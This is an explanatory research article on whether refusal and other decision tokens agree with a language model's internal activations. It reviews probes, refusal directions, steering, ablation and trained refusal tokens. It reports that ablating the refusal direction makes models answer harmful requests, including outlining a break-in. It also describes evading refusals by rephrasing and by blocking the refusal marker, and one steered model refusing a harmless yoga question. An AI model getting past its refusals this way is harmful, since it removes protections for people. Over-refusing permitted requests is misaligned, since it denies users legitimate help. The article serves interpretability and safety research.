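# Do the decision tokens a language model emits reflect its internal computation?

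## What decision tokens are and what faithful would mean

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens only carry content, but a *decision token* states a choice the model is making. Developers have trained some models to emit decision tokens such as a [refuse] or [respond] marker at the start of a reply, the opening of a call to an outside tool, a marker for "I don't know", or a marker that begins step-by-step reasoning. The letter a model gives as its answer in a multiple-choice test is also a decision token. A *control token* sets a mode of behaviour, and either a user places it in the prompt or the model emits it. Some tokens are both. For example, a [refuse] marker the model emits also shapes the text after it.

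Developers can easily read decision tokens because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step. They can log the probability of [refuse], compare it across requests and move the threshold at which the system declines. Researchers also read these decisions from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A decision token would be faithful if its probability agreed with that internal evidence. However, "agreed" can mean several things, and the internal evidence is also imperfect.

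### How a transformer emits a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. An attention step gathers information from the current position and all earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then processes the result:

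x ← x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position. Call the result h. Every token t in the vocabulary has its own output vector w_t, which the model learned in training. The dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is the token's *logit*, the score a token has before the model turns scores into probabilities:

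z_t = w_t · h

The softmax function does the turning. It exponentiates every logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Now suppose the model is at the *decision position*, the last position it reads before it emits the decision token, and the choice lies between [refuse] and [respond]. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides them, and the odds depend only on the difference between two logits. If the two tokens share practically all the probability between them, or if one simply ignores the rest of the vocabulary, then

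P(refuse) = sigmoid((w_refuse − w_respond) · h), where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

If [refuse] has a logit of 6.0 and [respond] has a logit of 3.8, the difference is 2.2, the odds are exp(2.2), or about nine to one, and the probability of [refuse] is 0.90. A difference of zero would give 0.50 and a difference of 4.4 would give 0.99, so the first step of 2.2 raises the probability by forty points and the second by only nine. This is why researchers often prefer to compare logit differences. The probability also depends on the temperature the developer sets for sampling. The system divides all logits by the temperature before the softmax, so at a temperature of 0.5 the difference doubles to 4.4 and the same internal state gives 0.99. Ranking requests by their probability of [refuse] gives the same order at either temperature.

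The formula has the same form as a logistic regression, with one fixed direction, w_refuse − w_respond, applied to one vector. In this narrow sense, a decision token necessarily reflects the model's internal computation, because its probability is computed from a linear readout of the last layer.

Researchers who want to read a decision from the activations usually train a *probe*, a small classifier, most often linear, that predicts some property from them. A linear probe has the same mathematical form as the token readout, but it often reads a middle layer and may read an earlier position, such as the end of the user's instruction. Researchers fit the probe to labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" while the model stays frozen, whereas developers train a decision token's output vectors together with the rest of the network to reproduce the decisions in the training data. The emitted token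 also goes back into the context, so every later token depends on it, while the probe's output has no effect on the model.

Some earlier computations do not reach the final state, and which ones do remains an open question. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They took a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, added it to the residual stream at layer 10, and tracked the log-probability of an ordinary refusal word through the later layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the states of intermediate layers (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026). The addition raised the refusal word's log-probability by 1.70 at layer 10 and by 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at the output. Without the addition, the word's log-probability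 at the output was already about −38, a probability of practically zero, so the experiment tested whether a signal persists to the output but not whether it can change a close decision.

The same direction did control the reply when Kompella and Mahajan added it at every generated token. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered, and 4% of the harmless ones. They showed this for only one model, which reasons at length before it answers. Still, in this case an internal signal controls what the model eventually does, even though the next-token probabilities at a single position barely reflect it.

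### Directions, steering and ablation: the case of refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example of reading and changing a decision in a model's activations. It covers 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. None of these models had a trained refusal token, so they refused in ordinary words.

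The method needs no classifier. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the formatting tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and position they subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

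This *difference-in-means* vector points from the typical harmless state to the typical harmful one. The result is one candidate for every combination of layer and position, and they kept the candidate that worked best in two kinds of intervention. The first is *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations during a run to see how the output changes:

x′ = x + r

The second is *ablation*, the removal of a direction or component to see what depends on it. Here it deletes whatever part of the activation lies along r, at every layer and position (r̂ is r scaled to length one):

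x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Both interventions worked in all 13 models. With the direction ablated, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions answered most of them. In Llama-3 8B, the share of refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablation otherwise had little effect on the models' abilities. Average losses were under one percentage point on most benchmarks, and scores dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This vector became known as the *refusal direction*.

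Two details of the procedure bear on decision tokens. To avoid generating a full reply for every test, Arditi and colleagues scored refusal from the probabilities of the first word alone. They picked the tokens that usually open a model's refusals ("I" for Llama-3 and Gemma, "I" and "As" for Qwen), added up their probabilities to get P, and took the log-odds:

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

*Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023), an earlier post by two of the same researchers, used an even simpler score, the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which is the two-token difference above. Researchers were therefore using ordinary opening words as makeshift decision tokens before anyone compared trained decision tokens with the refusal direction. These words are noisy signals because "I" also opens many helpful replies, and a reply that opens with a refusal can go on to comply.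 For example, the ablated Qwen 72B answered a request about breaking into a chemical facility with "I cannot" and then outlined the steps.

Arditi and colleagues also used the log-odds score to help choose the direction. They selected the candidate whose ablation lowered the score most on harmful instructions, provided that adding it raised the score above zero on harmless ones and that ablating it changed little else. Some of the agreement between the refusal direction and the first word therefore comes from this selection. However, they excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might merely block the output vectors of words such as "I". They also asked the modified Llama-3 8B to repeat the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", and it did, which showed that the ablation had removed a tendency to refuse but left the model able to produce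 the words.

Later work has superseded the account of refusal as a single direction. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and granted that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" as well as refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find several independent directions, and whole cones of directions, that all control refusal. They also showed that intervening on one direction can affect another at right angles to it, because later layers mix them. Zhao and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

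In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along any of the eleven had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The effect of ablation, however, depended on which direction was removed. On a mixed set of requests, removing the direction for any one category turned at most 14% of the model's refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from all eleven categories together turned 81%.

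The basic finding has nevertheless held up in newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that in eight models, including Qwen3.5, adding each model's own refusal direction to unaltered prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 2. So the activations contain something a decision token can agree with, but a comparison has to specify which direction, layer and position it uses.

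### Three kinds of agreement

*Behavioural agreement* holds when the model then does what the token indicated. *Informational agreement* holds when the token's probability ranks cases in the same order as a signal in the model's activations. *Causal agreement* holds when changing the internal signal changes the token and both depend on the same computation.

The table gives six invented requests to an invented model. The internal signal is the size of the activation along a refusal-related direction, and the last column is the token's probability after a researcher ablates that direction.

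| Request | P(refuse) | Internal signal | What the model does next | P(refuse) after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | 0.97 | 5.1 | Refuses | 0.97 |
| A phishing message | 0.90 | 4.0 | Warns, then writes it | 0.90 |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | 0.40 | 1.8 | Answers | 0.39 |
| How to kill a frozen process in Linux | 0.20 | 0.9 | Answers | 0.20 |
| Malware, in a request phrased as a poem | 0.05 | 4.4 | Writes it | 0.05 |
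| A pie recipe | 0.02 | 0.1 | Answers | 0.02 |

Behavioural agreement fails only for the phishing message, where the model most likely emits [refuse] and then complies. For the poem, the token and behaviour match, since the model indicates that it will respond and then does, but the internal signal is nearly as high as for the bomb.

A common measure of informational agreement is the *AUROC*, the chance that a signal scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If the three requests with an internal signal above 3 count as positive, there are nine pairs of a positive and a negative case. The token ranks the bomb and the phishing message above all three negatives, but the poem above only the pie, so it orders seven pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.78. Without the poem, its AUROC would be 1.0.

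Causal agreement fails in every row because ablating the direction does not change the token. AUROC can still be high in this case. The token and the internal signal might both respond to alarming words in the prompt, but through different routes in the network. They would then vary together on ordinary requests and diverge when an unusual prompt or further training affected only one route.

Behavioural agreement is the easiest of the three to measure because it needs only the text, but it is weak evidence that the token reflects an earlier decision. Once [refuse] is in the context, the model continues from it, so the token itself may cause the refusal that seems to confirm it. One way to test this is to replace the token with its opposite and see whether the reply changes to match.

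Causal evidence can mislead in two ways. First, a large enough intervention can put the network into states it never enters by itself. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction on harmless prompts, the activations moved far outside their usual range and the model got worse at predicting text. Ablating the direction largely avoided this. A comparison with random directions of the same size is therefore a minimum control. Second, a component may be enough to produce a decision without being needed for it. Arditi and Obeso copied the outputs of six attention heads (units of the attention step) from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one, and Llama-2-7b-chat refused a request for a pie recipe, or at least began to hedge. When they removed the same six heads on harmful prompts, the model still refused, because other pathways led to the same result. A convincing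 case for causal agreement therefore needs one intervention that creates the decision and another that removes it.

### Why a probe is not ground truth

A researcher trains a probe on stored activations from a model that has already been trained. The probe's accuracy shows what information those activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, it is therefore a mistake to treat the probe as the truth and judge the token against it.

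*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe may reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. The usual safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give words random labels and check how well the probe learns them. If it does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the model. Even if the probe passes this test, that does not show that the model uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers built training data so that a property was useless for the model's task, yet probes could still predict the property from the activations.

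The direct test of whether a model uses information is to remove it and measure how the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could read with 90% accuracy, cut the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. A probe could also read where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property reduced word prediction. Elazar and colleagues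 intervened late in the network, so BERT may have already used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The same possibility arises whenever a decision token doesn't depend on information that a mid-layer probe can read.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, a task whose correct algorithm is known. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream (with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder variants), but ablating that information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its matching opener, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points. The models may still use the depth information, because other interventions suggested that it helps the attention step find the right opener.

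In the experiment closest to this question, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*) compared a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B with the model's own margin between "True" and "False", logit(True) − logit(False). They used factual statements that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. They broke the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Then they ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how strongly the margin responds to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%.

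The gap narrowed in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. The shares were then 12% for shared features and 9% for probe-only ones. The study covered only one model and one task. It seems safe to conclude that the probe and the token drew on overlapping but mostly different features, and that the probe's weights alone could not identify which features mattered to the answer.

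Models differ in how strongly the information readable from their activations affects their predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were readable in four language models. Shifting activations along the directions that encode these relations worked fairly well for changing the predictions of two Llama models, but only weakly affected those of Qwen3 14B.

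Two probes on the same model can also disagree. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and applied them to failed attempts at mathematics problems. Some attempts contained a step after which no continuation recovered, and others stayed recoverable to the end. One probe tended to score the unrecoverable attempts higher (AUROC 0.76), while the other tended to score them lower (AUROC 0.40). The probes differed in their training labels and in several design choices, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The first probe was also only slightly better than a classifier that saw no activations. It predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 for the classifier, which used eleven simple features of the text.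 A comparison between a decision token and a probe needs a text-only baseline like this, because both may reflect something obvious in the prompt.

A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that changed the answer when they were altered, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the states for the same image regions, but altering those states had no effect on the answer.

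When a decision token and a probe disagree, the token may omit something that drives the model's behaviour, or the probe may detect something that the model doesn't use for this decision. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but intervening along the probe's direction can, if this changes the token or the behaviour and an intervention of the same size in a random direction does not.

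## Refusal tokens and the refusal directions in the same model

The models that Arditi and colleagues studied had no token reserved for refusal, so the researchers had to infer the decision from opening words such as "I". Developers can create a clearer signal by training a model to write a fixed marker before every refusal. William_S (2023) made an early proposal of this kind in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, with SORRYDAVE as the marker. In this scheme, the model writes the marker before its apology, the developer's software removes it before the user sees the reply, and users cannot enter it.

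The marker was attractive mainly because it let developers measure the probability of a refusal. If SORRYDAVE takes up several tokens, the developer multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of the whole marker, and can then refuse every request that scores above a chosen level. With ordinary sampling, a model that refuses with 99% probability still answers one attempt in a hundred on average, so a user who sends the same request a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

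William_S also suggested monitoring requests that score high but still get an answer, along with the users who send them. Testers could block the marker to find out what the model can do when its refusals fail, but so could anyone else with unrestricted access to the model. To address this, William_S proposed training the model to refuse at least the important requests even without the marker. The probability of SORRYDAVE would then be a lower bound on the probability of refusal.

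This bound holds only under a condition that the post leaves implicit. Let p be the probability of the marker, a the share of replies that refuse after the marker, and b the share that refuse without it. Then

P(refusal) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If every reply after the refusal token is a refusal (a = 1), the total probability of refusal is at least p for any value of b. If some are not, the total can fall below p. For example, it is 0.885 when p = 0.90, a = 0.95 and b = 0.30. The token's probability is therefore a safe lower bound only if the model always refuses after the token, or refuses often enough without it to make up the difference.

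The post also proposed a second marker, HELLNODAVE, for requests that could cause serious harm. The system might refuse a racist joke when the probability of SORRYDAVE exceeds 50%, but refuse bomb instructions when the probability of HELLNODAVE exceeds 1%. If these probabilities were well calibrated, a 1% threshold would be right when answering a request that should be refused does 99 times as much harm as refusing one that should be answered. The training does not guarantee that calibration, however.

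One commenter, eva_, doubted that the probability of refusal was the most meaningful thing to measure, because users can always rephrase a request to avoid triggering the trained refusal. The malware poem in the invented table above is an example. A marker makes refusals easier to count but does not help when the model fails to detect a request it should refuse.

### How a model learns to emit [refuse]

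Jain and colleagues put the idea into practice in December 2024 under the name *refusal tokens*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on conversations in which every refusal began with [refuse] and every ordinary answer with [respond]. The refusals came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out, and from temporal questions, which ask about things beyond the model's knowledge cutoff. Jain and colleagues wanted to offer different refusal rates to different users without the usual method of training several models on different proportions of refusals.

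The training objective shows what such a token can be expected to reflect. For a request x, a marker m and a reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, standard fine-tuning minimises

loss = −log P(m | x) − Σ log P(yᵢ | x, m, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The first term is the loss of a logistic classifier that reads the final state at the decision position. It rewards the model for predicting whether a request like this one gets a refusal in the training data, which may differ from what the model would have done before fine-tuning. The second term trains the model to write the reply with the correct marker already in the context. Since refusals always follow [refuse] and answers always follow [respond], the model can learn to rely on the marker when it writes the reply.

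Training a model to begin with [refuse] or [respond] may also make it compute the decision earlier than an ordinary model does, which would make the token a better record of that decision. The model must have computed some decision by the time it chooses between the two tokens, whereas an ordinary model can open with "I" and still go on to help or refuse.

After training, the operator can insert [refuse] whenever its probability exceeds a threshold T, instead of sampling it. *Refusal tokens* let the operator raise or lower refusal rates this way without further training. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which detects stock replies from the first step of generation, describes how to compare thresholds without generating replies. The operator runs each prompt through the model once, records the probability of [refuse], and uses these records to work out which prompts would be refused at any given threshold.

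The sweep counts [refuse] tokens, so it gives the true refusal rate only if a refusal follows each one. Jain and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. The training objective suggests that it is most likely to fail when an operator lowers the threshold and the system inserts [refuse] before requests for which the model would have preferred [respond]. The training data contain no examples that pair a token favouring refusal with a request favouring an answer. An operator who wants to know the refusal rate at a low threshold still has to generate the replies and read them.

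Nevertheless, the way refusal rates rise and fall with the threshold is good evidence of behavioural agreement. The request and the weights stay the same and only the token changes, so any change in the reply must come from the token. This is the replacement test described earlier, applied to many prompts at once. It shows that the token affects the text that follows, but not that the model's earlier computation determines the token. Even a token drawn at random could pass the test if the model had learned to follow it.

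Changing the threshold also cannot correct a bad ranking. In the invented table, the malware poem has a refusal probability of 0.05 and the question about a frozen Linux process has 0.20, so any threshold low enough to block the poem also blocks the Linux question. Better ranking has to come from the training data, which is the purpose of contrast examples, harmless requests that resemble the ones a model should refuse. Without these examples, a model could fit the first term of the loss by reacting to words such as "kill" or "bomb". Adding them makes the model distinguish requests that share those words, so the token is more likely to depend on what the user is requesting.

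Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five separate refusal tokens, one for each category in CoCoNot:

- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with a body or feelings
- incomplete requests, which leave out something needed for an answer
- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer
- requests with safety concerns
- unsupported requests, which need abilities the model lacks

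An operator can set a threshold for each token, so that the model refuses dangerous requests more readily than vague ones. In the five-token version, the token also indicates a reason for the refusal, which is a more specific claim about the model's state than the decision alone.

### Category directions in the published model

In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026), Alagharu, Singh and colleagues report that, in that five-token model, fine-tuning with the category tokens "induces separable, category-aligned directions in the residual stream". They extracted one steering vector per category and used the vectors to change the model's replies.

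Their method first uses a small linear probe to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. If the prompt is harmful, they add a category vector that pushes the model towards refusal. If it is benign, they steer the model away from refusal. A second version replaces the separate vectors with a single learned operation. It measures the activation along a few combined category directions and adds a correction of the form U(Vᵀz), where z is the activation and U and V are narrow matrices. They first whiten the activations, rescaling them so that directions with a large natural spread do not dominate. They train the operation with a refusal loss and a penalty for changing the model's output distribution.

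Both versions made the model refuse more harmful prompts and fewer benign ones across the safety benchmarks. The learned operation also worked on other variants of the same architecture without retraining. These results are useful for controlling refusals, but they are weaker evidence than they appear to be that the tokens agree with the model's internal state, because of how Alagharu and colleagues seem to have extracted the vectors.

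The documentation of their code describes the data for the steering vectors as prompts "with refusal category tokens appended", and another script caches the activations of the final token. If the two scripts work together as these descriptions suggest, the activations come from the position of the category token. The residual stream at that position starts as the token's embedding, which is the same for every prompt in a category and differs between categories. Later layers add to this embedding but don't necessarily erase it. A difference in means between two categories would therefore include the difference between their tokens' embeddings, and the categories would be separable even if the model had computed nothing about the requests. Appending "apple" to one set of prompts and "pear" to another could produce equally clean clusters in any language model.

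The agreement between token and direction would then be partly circular, and the steering results would mean something different. Adding a vector taken from the position of a refusal token may have much the same effect as inserting the token, after which the model continues as it was trained to. Steering would then show again that the token affects the text that follows, which threshold control had already established. The scripts have one-line descriptions, so the code may differ in detail, and the probe that routes the steering uses a separate set of cached activations. Researchers can avoid the problem by extracting the vectors one position earlier, at the decision position, before any category token has entered the context.

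### The same categories in models without the tokens

Even a cleaner extraction would not show whether the refusal tokens created the category directions. The eleven-direction study by Joad and colleagues works as a control because five of its eleven kinds of refusal are the same CoCoNot categories, and the models it covered (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat) have no trained refusal tokens. In Gemma, they measured the activations just before the reply begins, so no marker could have leaked into them.

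Noise does not seem to explain the cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds of refusal. Each direction came from only 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, so Joad and colleagues checked for noise by drawing fresh sets of prompts from the same category and computing its direction again. Repeated estimates for the five CoCoNot categories had average similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. The directions also formed sensible groups, with safety and content-policy refusals in one group and refusals over missing information or missing abilities in another.

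An ordinary chat model therefore already separates the categories that the five tokens name. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentages of harmful and benign prompts, in that order, that the model refused when steered along one of the five shared directions. Without steering, both numbers are 50, because Joad and colleagues built the test set so that the model refused half of each group.

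| Direction added | Gemma: harmful / benign | Llama: harmful / benign | Qwen: harmful / benign | Most common kind of refusal in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 | Missing information (76%) |
| Indeterminate | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 | Lack of ability (92%) |
| Safety | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 93 / 98 | Safety (56%) |
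| Unsupported | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 | Lack of ability (100%) |

In almost every cell, the two numbers rise together. The exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and practically none in Qwen. In Gemma, the stated reason for refusal varies with the direction. Steering along the humanizing direction produced refusals based on the model's inability to act in the world, even in reply to harmful requests. This pattern was less regular in Llama and Qwen, where the humanizing direction produced mainly safety refusals.

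Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama to explain why different directions have similar effects. A small core of features was active across all eleven kinds of refusal, and a long tail of other features appeared in only one or a few. Adding just ten refusal features reproduced the same trade-off, while random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. On this account, each category direction is a different mixture of the shared core, which drives the decision to refuse, and its own tail, which affects how the refusal sounds.

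Ablation complicates this account, because removing the direction for safety refusals made refusals of dangerous requests fall sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four other CoCoNot categories. The mixed direction also had a smaller advantage over single directions outside Gemma. In Qwen, it turned 87% of refusals into answers, compared with 74% for the direction for wrongly refused benign prompts alone. The amount of refusal that depends on shared components therefore varies between models, and the Gemma figures may not hold for a model with trained refusal tokens.

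Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a second control in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared refusals of questions the model cannot know the answer to with refusals of unsafe requests. They used 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. One prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, one asks for something sensitive, and two are closely matched versions that the model can answer. Most refusal directions may partly encode the topics of the prompts, and this matching controls for that.

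Son and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on safety refusals could also identify knowledge refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals did poorly at identifying safety refusals, with 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They describe refusal as a process in which the decision to refuse forms first and later layers specify the reason.

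Son and colleagues also fine-tuned each of three models on both kinds of refusal without refusal tokens, which gives some idea of what the refusal data alone might do. The similarity between the two directions changed little, falling from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. However, the prompts were clear cases, because they kept only those on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

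### What the training may have added

The two controls make it unlikely that refusal tokens created the category structure, but training on the tokens could still have sharpened it. In the last layer, it must have done so to some extent. The model can give the safety token a high probability on dangerous requests and the incomplete token a high probability on vague ones only if its final states differ along those tokens' output vectors. If the tokens are accurate, the categories must therefore be separable in that layer. The remaining question is whether training also changed the middle layers or only attached new output vectors to distinctions that were already present.

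The steering results of Alagharu and colleagues do not settle this. They increased refusals of harmful prompts while reducing refusals of benign ones, whereas Joad and colleagues could only improve one at the expense of the other. The probe probably explains most of the difference, because Alagharu and colleagues used it to push harmful prompts towards refusal and benign prompts away from refusal, while Joad and colleagues pushed every prompt in the same direction. A single refusal direction combined with a good probe might do equally well. Showing that the category vectors themselves contribute something would require running the same probe with one shared direction and comparing the results.

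The models needed to isolate the effect of the tokens are public. Hugging Face hosts four related versions of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Judging by their names, one was trained without refusal messages, one with refusals and contrast examples but no token, one with the same data and a single token, and one with the category tokens. If category directions at the decision position are as distinct in the model trained on refusals without a token as in the one with category tokens, the refusal data were enough to make them that distinct. If they are clearly more distinct in the model with category tokens, the tokens contributed to the difference.

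### The missing comparison

None of this work compares the probability of [refuse] with the refusal direction prompt by prompt, and no published study appears to have done so for a model with a trained refusal token. Jain and colleagues measured the token, and Alagharu and colleagues measured directions, each alongside the reply. Informational and causal agreement between the token and the direction remain untested, although the models are available and the experiment would take little compute.

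The closest result comes from a model with no trained refusal token. *Refusal Steering* (2025) measured how far the activations of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking lie along a refusal vector and compared this with a refusal confidence score. The correlation peaked at 0.835 in layer 42. This is high, but it could be inflated because it is the best value among all layers and the steering vector at that layer was fitted on the same dataset. The result makes informational agreement plausible for a trained refusal token but does not measure it.

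Other studies include measures that would allow a comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses both the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction and a proxy based on the leading tokens of the reply, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It computed the direction from refused and non-refused prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones. *Do Stop Me Now* points out that first-token measures of this kind require someone to list the refusal openings by hand. A trained [refuse] token makes the list unnecessary.

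To run the missing test, a researcher would give the single-token model a varied set of prompts, stop at the decision position, and record the logit of [refuse] minus the logit of [respond]. In the same pass, the researcher would record the activations at every layer, both at the decision position and at the end of the user's instruction. The researcher would compute the refusal direction from a separate set of prompts and append no marker to any prompt in either set. Projecting each activation onto that direction would give a second score for every prompt, and the researcher could then check whether the two scores rank the prompts alike.

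The choice of layer strongly affects how much agreement between a refusal token and a refusal direction reveals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a late layer of Qwen3-1.7B to separate refusals from wrong answers. The ten vocabulary tokens that scored highest against the probe's direction were all versions of "as". The model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe had learned to detect the first word of the coming reply. In a model with a [refuse] token, a late-layer probe could likewise recover the token's own output vector. High agreement between the token and the direction would then be almost guaranteed and would reveal little. Agreement with a direction from a middle layer, or from the end of the instruction, would mean more.

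The choice of refusal direction also needs care, because the usual contrast is between harmful requests that a model refuses and benign requests that it answers, which differ in both harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from this contrast and another from refused and answered benign requests. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The second direction was somewhat less stable when they recomputed it from new prompts (0.77, against 0.92 for the usual one), but noise of this size cannot explain such a low similarity. If [refuse] also has a high probability on wrongly refused benign requests, the usual direction could miss them, and the token would look unfaithful only because the researcher had chosen the wrong direction. It would be sensible to test several directions, including one that compares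 refused harmful requests with answered harmful ones.

A simple correlation over all prompts would also be misleading. For example, the token's probability and the internal signal might both be higher for every one of 50 obviously harmful prompts than for any of 50 obviously benign ones, yet be unrelated within each group. The two scores would agree on the order of all 2,500 pairs that mix the groups and, by chance, about half of the 2,450 pairs within groups, or about 75% of all pairs. But the token's probability would carry no information about the internal signal beyond what anyone could see from the prompt. The comparison should therefore be made within groups, such as harmful requests that the model refused, harmful ones it answered, benign ones it refused and benign ones it answered. A classifier that reads only the text of the prompt should serve as a baseline.

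To test causal agreement, the researcher would measure how the logit difference changes when the direction is ablated in the middle layers and when it is added on benign prompts. Random directions of the same size would serve as controls. The researcher would also have to let the model finish its replies, once with the marker it prefers and once with the opposite marker inserted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* likewise scores both the first token and the full reply.

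If ablating the refusal direction lowers the probability of [refuse] and makes the model answer, the token and the reply both depend on that direction. If the model answers but the probability of [refuse] doesn't change, the token depends on a separate computation and would be a poor monitor for attacks on the refusal mechanism. Ablation may also lower the probability of [refuse] but leave the model still refusing when the researcher inserts the token. The direction would then influence whether the model emits the token, and the token would influence the reply. This would suit an operator well, because the decision to refuse would pass through the token.

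Existing evidence gives some reason to expect fairly good informational agreement on ordinary requests, because the token and the refusal directions distinguish much the same cases, and the directions for different kinds of refusal overlap considerably. Causal agreement is harder to predict. Joad and colleagues found that many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests survive ablation of the safety direction. If the single [refuse] token behaves like refusals in ordinary models, removing that direction should lower the token's probability much more on dangerous requests than on incomplete or unsupported ones. The token would then reflect several partly separate internal decisions, and its agreement with any one direction would depend on the kind of request.

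## Models that recognise harm but do not refuse, and the reverse

Most chat models have no trained [refuse] token, so the first word of the reply, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", serves as the decision token. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that a chat model without step-by-step reasoning must decide whether to refuse before it writes this word. The activations just before the first word should therefore show whether a model that answers a harmful request has missed the harm or has recognised it and answered anyway.

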